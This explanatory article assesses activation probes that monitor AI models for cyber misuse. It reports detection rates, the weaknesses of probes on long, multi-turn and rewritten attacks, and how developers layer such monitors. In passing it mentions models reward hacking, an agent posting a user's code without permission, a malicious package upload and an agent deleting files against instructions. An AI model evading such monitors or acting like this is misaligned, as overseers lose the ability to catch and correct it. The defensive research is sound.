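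Suppose one request in 10,000 violates a rule, and a probe catches 90% of violations (its recall) but wrongly flags 1% of permitted requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are violations, and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted requests, so fewer than 1% of the requests it flags are violations. Blocking every flagged request would stop about 111 permitted requests for each violation prevented.

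For half the alarms to be genuine, the probe could wrongly flag only about one permitted request in 11,000. Few tests are large enough to measure a rate that low.

A second check on the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the probe and its mistakes are independent, it correctly flags 81 violations and raises about 100 false alarms, while examining only 1% of the traffic. In practice, their mistakes probably overlap, because both can flag a legitimate question about a computer virus. The second check also can't recover the ten violations that the probe missed.

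The same probe would be far more useful against a common violation. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the intended task, and Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models did this in 50–96% of runs on three benchmarks. If 500,000 of a million runs contained reward hacking, a probe with 90% recall and 1% false alarms would raise 450,000 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones.

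### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate ones. A request to find weaknesses in code, for instance, could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. The team trained probes on activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, using mostly short prompts, including 1,928 attack requests that security experts had selected and labelled.

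A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of much longer ones. The long inputs were short requests surrounded by code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The probe misses harmful requests in long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 5, all other tokens score −1, and an average above zero raises an alarm. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request leaves the average close to −1, so the probe misses it. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.9% of long attacks, probably because the small weights on so many other tokens added up.

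Kramár and colleagues tried two ways to keep the signal from being diluted:

- **MultiMax** uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average. In the example, the score is 5 however long the prompt is. But a long harmless prompt gives the probe many chances to find one misleading token. One version missed no long attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.
- **Rolling windows** take a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, then use the highest of these averages. Ten consecutive tokens from the harmful request would score 5. With equal weights, a single stray token scoring 5 among nine scoring −1 would give only −0.4.

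A rolling-window probe was selected for further tests. The table compares it with the two earlier designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test | Linear average | Attention probe | Rolling windows | Prompted Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security requests | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
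| False alarms: ordinary long requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known adversarial prompts | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten by another model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The rolling windows largely solved the problem of length, but the probe still missed a quarter of the attacks over several turns, which begin innocently and become malicious later. This may be because the training data contained only 41 of them. The probe missed a larger share of the rewritten attacks, which Kramár and colleagues had checked still drew harmful answers from the model. They acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

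An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. The best design performed about as well overall as the probe trained on long prompts. However, the search used some long prompts to choose between designs, so this is weaker evidence that a design developed only on short prompts would handle long ones.

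To choose thresholds, the researchers gave the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, not to numbers of requests, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million requests, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 requests, while ten percentage points of missed attacks is ten. At that attack rate, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

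### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with prompted Gemini, using two thresholds. The software allows a request if its probe score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Gemini classifies requests that score in between. With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a request scoring 1 would go to Gemini, while one scoring −4 would be allowed without using Gemini.

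One such combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The most accurate version forwarded about 8% of requests according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The accuracy gain is less certain than the cost saving, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the researchers used test data to choose the best operating point.

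The combination helps only when the probe gives an intermediate score. If a rewritten attack gets a very low score, it never reaches Gemini. A developer could lower the bottom threshold to catch more of these attacks, but would have to pay for Gemini to check many more ordinary requests.

These probes monitor only user input. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could detect a harmful answer while the model was writing it.

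### Detecting harm during a conversation

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that scores every token that Reflection AI's language model, Beam, reads or writes in a conversation. A small recurrent network carries information forward, so each score can depend on earlier tokens.

The labels are unusually detailed. A language model first divides each conversation into passages that contain a single request, action or explanation. It then classifies each passage by answering a fixed set of questions about the cyber policy. When an answer is uncertain, it can follow the branches for both possible answers, and it labels the passage only if both lead to the same verdict. If a user asks for help stealing passwords and Beam refuses, the request counts as harmful and the refusal as harmless. A probe trained on these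 labels can therefore flag the request without flagging the refusal.

Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on just over a million labelled passages. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model prompted to judge the text.

Part of this difference comes from the thresholds, because the probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%). The probe still scored higher on a fairer measure, AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates up to 10%, with 0.884 compared with 0.781 for Kimi K3. But the probe was trained on labels from the same system that labelled the test set, which gave it an advantage over Kimi K3, which saw only a written policy.

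The probe's advantage was mainly in locating harm within a conversation. When the task was only to decide whether a conversation contained any harm, the probe detected 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. On a separate set of single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

Locating harm matters because if the first harmful passage contains an irreversible command, an alarm in a later passage comes too late to stop it. Among 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alarm came before the first harmful passage in 10%, during it in 56% and after it in 28%. The other 6% triggered no alarm.

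Checking each token before releasing it caused little delay. With 64 users, when the probe shared a processor with Beam, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and Beam produced 4.8% less output. Giving the probe its own processor cut that loss to 0.6%.

### From simulated attacks to real use

Some of the training conversations came from an automated attacker that tried to make models carry out harmful tasks. In some of these conversations, the models' commands ran on isolated computers. In others, a language model simulated the results, which takes fewer resources but can produce contradictions in long sessions.

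Simulated command results were nearly as useful for training as real ones. On test conversations where the commands really ran, a probe trained only on simulated execution scored 0.892 on the restricted AUROC, compared with 0.903 for a probe trained on real execution. This difference could be due to chance. Performance also barely changed when a probe was trained on real execution and tested on simulations.

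A probe trained only on the automated attacks generalized much less well to other sources, scoring 0.937 on new automated attacks but 0.698 on conversations from deployment and outside suppliers. Including those sources in a training set of similar size raised the second score to 0.836. Realistic computer responses therefore seem to matter less than realistic users and tasks.

The probe raised few false alarms on harmless coding sessions, flagging 0.56% of 3,217 sessions at the main threshold and 0.09% at a stricter one. But at the stricter threshold, it also detected fewer harmful deployment conversations, 72.7% instead of 92.5%.

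Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an adaptive attacker had already used against Beam. About 8.27% of the attempts had succeeded, but only 0.56% both succeeded and evaded the probe. Still, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't show how well the probe would resist someone who could test attacks against it.

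Their probe needs access to Beam's activations and applies one fixed policy, so using it with another model or policy would require new training. The researchers leave open whether it would work in other deployed systems.

### How far developers rely on activation monitors

Monitors that read activations are becoming more important because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A monitor that reads only text may therefore miss more of what leads to an action.

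Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team was not judging trained probes for cyberattacks, although the misses in the Gemini tests support similar caution about probes.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) likewise describes activation probes as only the first layer of its internal monitoring. The other layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. Training can also change a model so that probes miss what it does.

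### Detecting one kind of misuse or reading permission

Like a model's refusals, the cyber probes respond to a kind of content, not to what a particular user has permitted. For example, when an agent posted its user's code on a forum without permission, it did not carry out a cyberattack, so even a perfect cyber probe would not have flagged it.

A developer could add more probes, such as Goodfire's for reward hacking, but would have to anticipate each kind of violation. False alarms would also accumulate. If 20 probes each wrongly flagged 1% of permitted requests, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 18%.

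A general probe would detect whether the model represents its next action as permitted, whatever the rule. Learned validity predictors come close to this in games, but training them requires a program that supplies the correct answers. Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that detect whatever behaviour a user describes in writing. This would avoid training a new probe for each rule, but such a probe would still detect the described behaviour rather than whether the model represents it as permitted.

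Even a probe that accurately detects whether a model represents an action as permitted would miss violations that the model wrongly represents as permitted. For example, if Claude Mythos 5's activations represented its upload of a malicious package as permitted, this general probe would have raised no alarm, while a probe for cyberattacks might have recognised the attack. The cyber probe would not help with an agent that knowingly deleted last year's accounts after its user had told it not to, because deleting a file is usually harmless.
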